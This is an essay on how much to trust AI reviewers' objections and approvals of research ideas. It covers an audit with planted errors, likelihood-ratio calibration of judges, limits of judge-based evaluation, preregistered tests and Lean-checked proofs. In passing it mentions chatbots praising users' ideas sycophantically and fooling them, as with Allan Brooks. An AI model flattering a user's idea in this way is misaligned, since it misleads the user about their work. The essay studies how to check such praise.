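A user has to take the verdict "promising" on trust, but can check the objection "these percentages add up to 104%" with a calculator. If the user asks for objections, a false one wastes the time it takes to check, rather than misleading them about the whole idea as a false approval would.

How much time a model's objection deserves depends on the kind of objection. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) gave twelve AI reviewers 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. On unaltered copies, the stronger systems' objections to the mathematics were clearly false 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Their general objections, such as a contradiction between the abstract and the results, were clearly false 3% of the time. Even a user with limited time should therefore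 work through the disputed step before abandoning a derivation. Computer algebra helped to settle the mathematical objections, but a panel of models judged the general ones, so the 3% may leave out mistakes that the panel shared with the reviewers.

Software can do some of the checking. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, wrote scripts to recalculate numbers in the astrophysics papers. It found 91% of the numerical errors that the researchers had planted, compared with 79% for the same model without tools. It could also have downloaded the cited papers, but never did. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, has to read the cited papers. It found 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. It had no such advantage in machine learning, perhaps because the models' training data already covered that literature well. A user can do something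 similar by asking for the passage, calculation or source behind each objection.

An empty list of objections is still only a verdict, and its value depends on how many flaws the model usually misses.

### Measuring the judge on known flaws

To measure how many errors the reviewers missed, Zubeldia and colleagues had a model plant 357 errors in copies of the 30 papers. The errors were in citations, numbers, mathematics or general consistency, and ranged from subtle (a wrong sign in a minor term) to blatant (a cited paper's conclusion reversed). All the papers appeared after the reviewing models' knowledge cut-offs. Each reviewer was given either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions on what to check. The table shows the share of planted errors that the reviewers found.

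| Reviewer | Astrophysics, short request | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, short request | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Claude Code | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |

Suppose an astrophysics paper has a 50% chance of containing one error of this kind. If the reviewer never raises false alarms, a clean report from Gemini 3.1 Pro after the short request lowers that chance only to 47%. A clean report from GPT-5.5 with the detailed instructions lowers it to 28%. Two open models that other researchers trained specifically for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors in either field, so their clean reports would barely lower the chance of an error.

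The detailed instructions made the models more accurate, not just harsher. On the machine learning papers, GPT-5.5's detection rate for planted errors rose by 17 percentage points, while its false objections to the unaltered copies fell from 12 to 9. By contrast, the strict prompt in *SoundnessBench* told models to reject proposals when in doubt, and it didn't make them better at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. Telling a model which checks to carry out seems to help more than telling it to be strict.

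Anyone can calibrate a judge's overall verdict in the same way. Suppose a research group collects 50 sound proposals and 50 flawed ones from its own field, and the judge approves 46 of the sound ones and 31 of the flawed ones. Its approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.92 / 0.62, or about 1.5. If a new idea has a 20% chance of being sound, approval raises that to 27% and rejection lowers it to 5%. With only 100 items, the true ratio for an approval could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.9, which would put the probability after approval between 23% and 32%. Even 32% is too low for the judge's approval to settle whether the idea is sound.

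The measurement applies only to the model version and wording tested. It is weak evidence of how the model would respond after a user adds three weeks of enthusiastic conversation, and an update to the model can make it obsolete. The planted flaws must also resemble those in real ideas. Teo and colleagues planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 papers and asked people to inspect 50 of them. In 34% of cases, the altered text did not flow coherently from one sentence to the next, which may have made the contradictions easier to find than real mistakes. Planted errors also have to be objective and easy to locate. Zubeldia and colleagues did not test whether their reviewers notice a missing control group or a pointless research question.

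Once the error rates are known, they can also correct a count. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds them into its estimates, and points out that most evaluations instead treat the judge's output as the truth or rely on rough corrections. In the simplest version,

share of sound ideas = (share approved − false-positive rate) / (approval rate for sound ideas − false-positive rate).

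If the research group's judge approved 70% of a large collection of ideas, the estimated share of sound ideas would be (0.70 − 0.62) / (0.92 − 0.62), or about 27%.

Such corrections still need reliable labels from people or tests, and a judge's verdicts can replace surprisingly few of them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, studied the task of estimating how often a model's answers are right. An evaluator has true labels for a few answers and a judge's verdicts on very many. The evaluator takes the average verdict and corrects it by the judge's average error on the labelled answers. With unlimited verdicts and the best such correction, the labels are worth

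1 / (1 − r²)

times their number, where r is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, this factor can't exceed two. However many verdicts the judge produces, the evaluator needs at least half as many true labels as without it.

In the experiments, the saving was usually smaller, and it exceeded a factor of two only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. The research group's judge would save far less than the limit allows. Its verdicts have a correlation of 0.36 with the truth on the 100 proposals, so 100 expert labels plus any number of its verdicts would be worth about 115 expert labels.

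Dorner and colleagues also show that a highly accurate judge can still have a large bias. A judge that grades 90% of answers correctly can overstate a model's score by ten percentage points if all its errors are approvals of wrong answers. Their theorem concerns averages over many answers, not the verdict on a single idea. But it matters for ideas at the edge of a field, because the judge is unlikely to have more relevant information than the person or model that proposed them.

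### Predictions that could fail

An experiment can provide much stronger evidence than a calibrated judge. Suppose a predicted result will appear 80% of the time if a hypothesis is right and 5% of the time if it is wrong. Seeing that result gives a likelihood ratio of 16, which raises a 20% chance that the hypothesis is right to 80%. About seven independent approvals from the research group's judge would do the same, but models' approvals are rarely independent.

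The 5% figure holds only if the researcher decides in advance what counts as success. Someone who tries ten independent analyses and reports the best one has a 40% chance of finding a "success" by luck. Even if a correct hypothesis always succeeds, the ratio falls to 2.5, and a 20% chance that the hypothesis is correct rises only to 38%. This is why eggsyntax tells people to state a specific, quantitative hypothesis and to preregister it, which means publishing the prediction and the planned analysis before collecting data.

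Some readers objected more to this part of the procedure than to the prompt. One pointed out that science also includes observation, building equipment and finding a simpler theory that makes the same predictions, none of which requires a new experiment. eggsyntax largely agreed, but worried that people fooled by a chatbot would assume their own idea was an exception. The objection describes science correctly, but someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot's praise still needs evidence from outside the conversation. A theory that makes no new predictions should at least fit existing data as well as the accepted one does.

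Many claims are easy to test. Another reader said that anyone who thinks they have found a faster sorting algorithm can just run it. Allan Brooks believed his theory could break encryption, so he could have asked a friend to encrypt a short message and then tried to read it.

A model can help design the test for an idea. *NOVA-Test*, an audit for machine-generated hypotheses, requires a plan for falsifying each one. Judges scored the resulting hypotheses as more falsifiable than those from a single request (4.79 against 4.46), but writing the plan doesn't show whether the hypothesis would survive the test.

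An experiment tests an idea without relying on anyone's opinion of it. It can still be badly designed, and a successful one may support a rival explanation equally well.

### A proof that a computer checks

In mathematics, an outside test can cover the whole argument. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, usually by software such as Lean. Formal proofs used to be extremely laborious to produce. The one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, but in 2026 Anthropic's models formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

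On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with Lean code. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) roughly describes the conjecture as the claim that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is good enough. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human had yet understood the proof. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

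A referee would normally reject a paper that nobody can follow, and a chatbot's assurance that it was correct would be weak evidence. But Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones, whether or not people can follow it and however confident or sycophantic the model that wrote it. OpenAI's model thus established a result without any model's approval. By contrast, three papers from the same release that had no Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, according to Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

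People still have to check that the formal statement is the intended one. Xena Project gives an example that appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a solution and the statement is false. No proof of that statement could pass, but a different mistake can produce a statement that is true and easy to prove but isn't the intended theorem. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.

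Reading a theorem's statement is usually much less work than reading its proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. A person needs to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, though those can also be long. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formalised, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions.

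Some projects therefore have people settle what a statement means before the machine proves it. In *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026), mathematicians wrote and audited the formal statement for each of the 341 tasks, and the AI had to supply the proof. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) presents a system that stops to ask the author whenever a statement has more than one possible reading.

Even when the formal statement is right, a successful check doesn't validate the written proof that accompanies the code. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the argument in the paper. The theorem is still proved if the formal statement is faithful, but someone who studies the paper may be learning a different argument, possibly a faulty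 one. Someone also has to run the check. When Anthropic asked the Xena Project blogger to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory, and he would not vouch for the result until he had compiled the code on a much larger machine. Lean itself has also had a bug of a kind that can make it accept a false proof.

Most ideas people bring to chatbots are not theorems, and a formal proof establishes only what follows from its assumptions. A proof could show that an epidemic model implies a second wave, but not that the real epidemic behaves like the model.

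Lean also can't determine whether a theorem matters. One reader who replied to eggsyntax reviews conference papers and often finds submissions correct but not interesting. The Unique Games Conjecture became important without a proof, because researchers showed that, if true, it would settle how well computers can approximate the answers to many optimisation problems.
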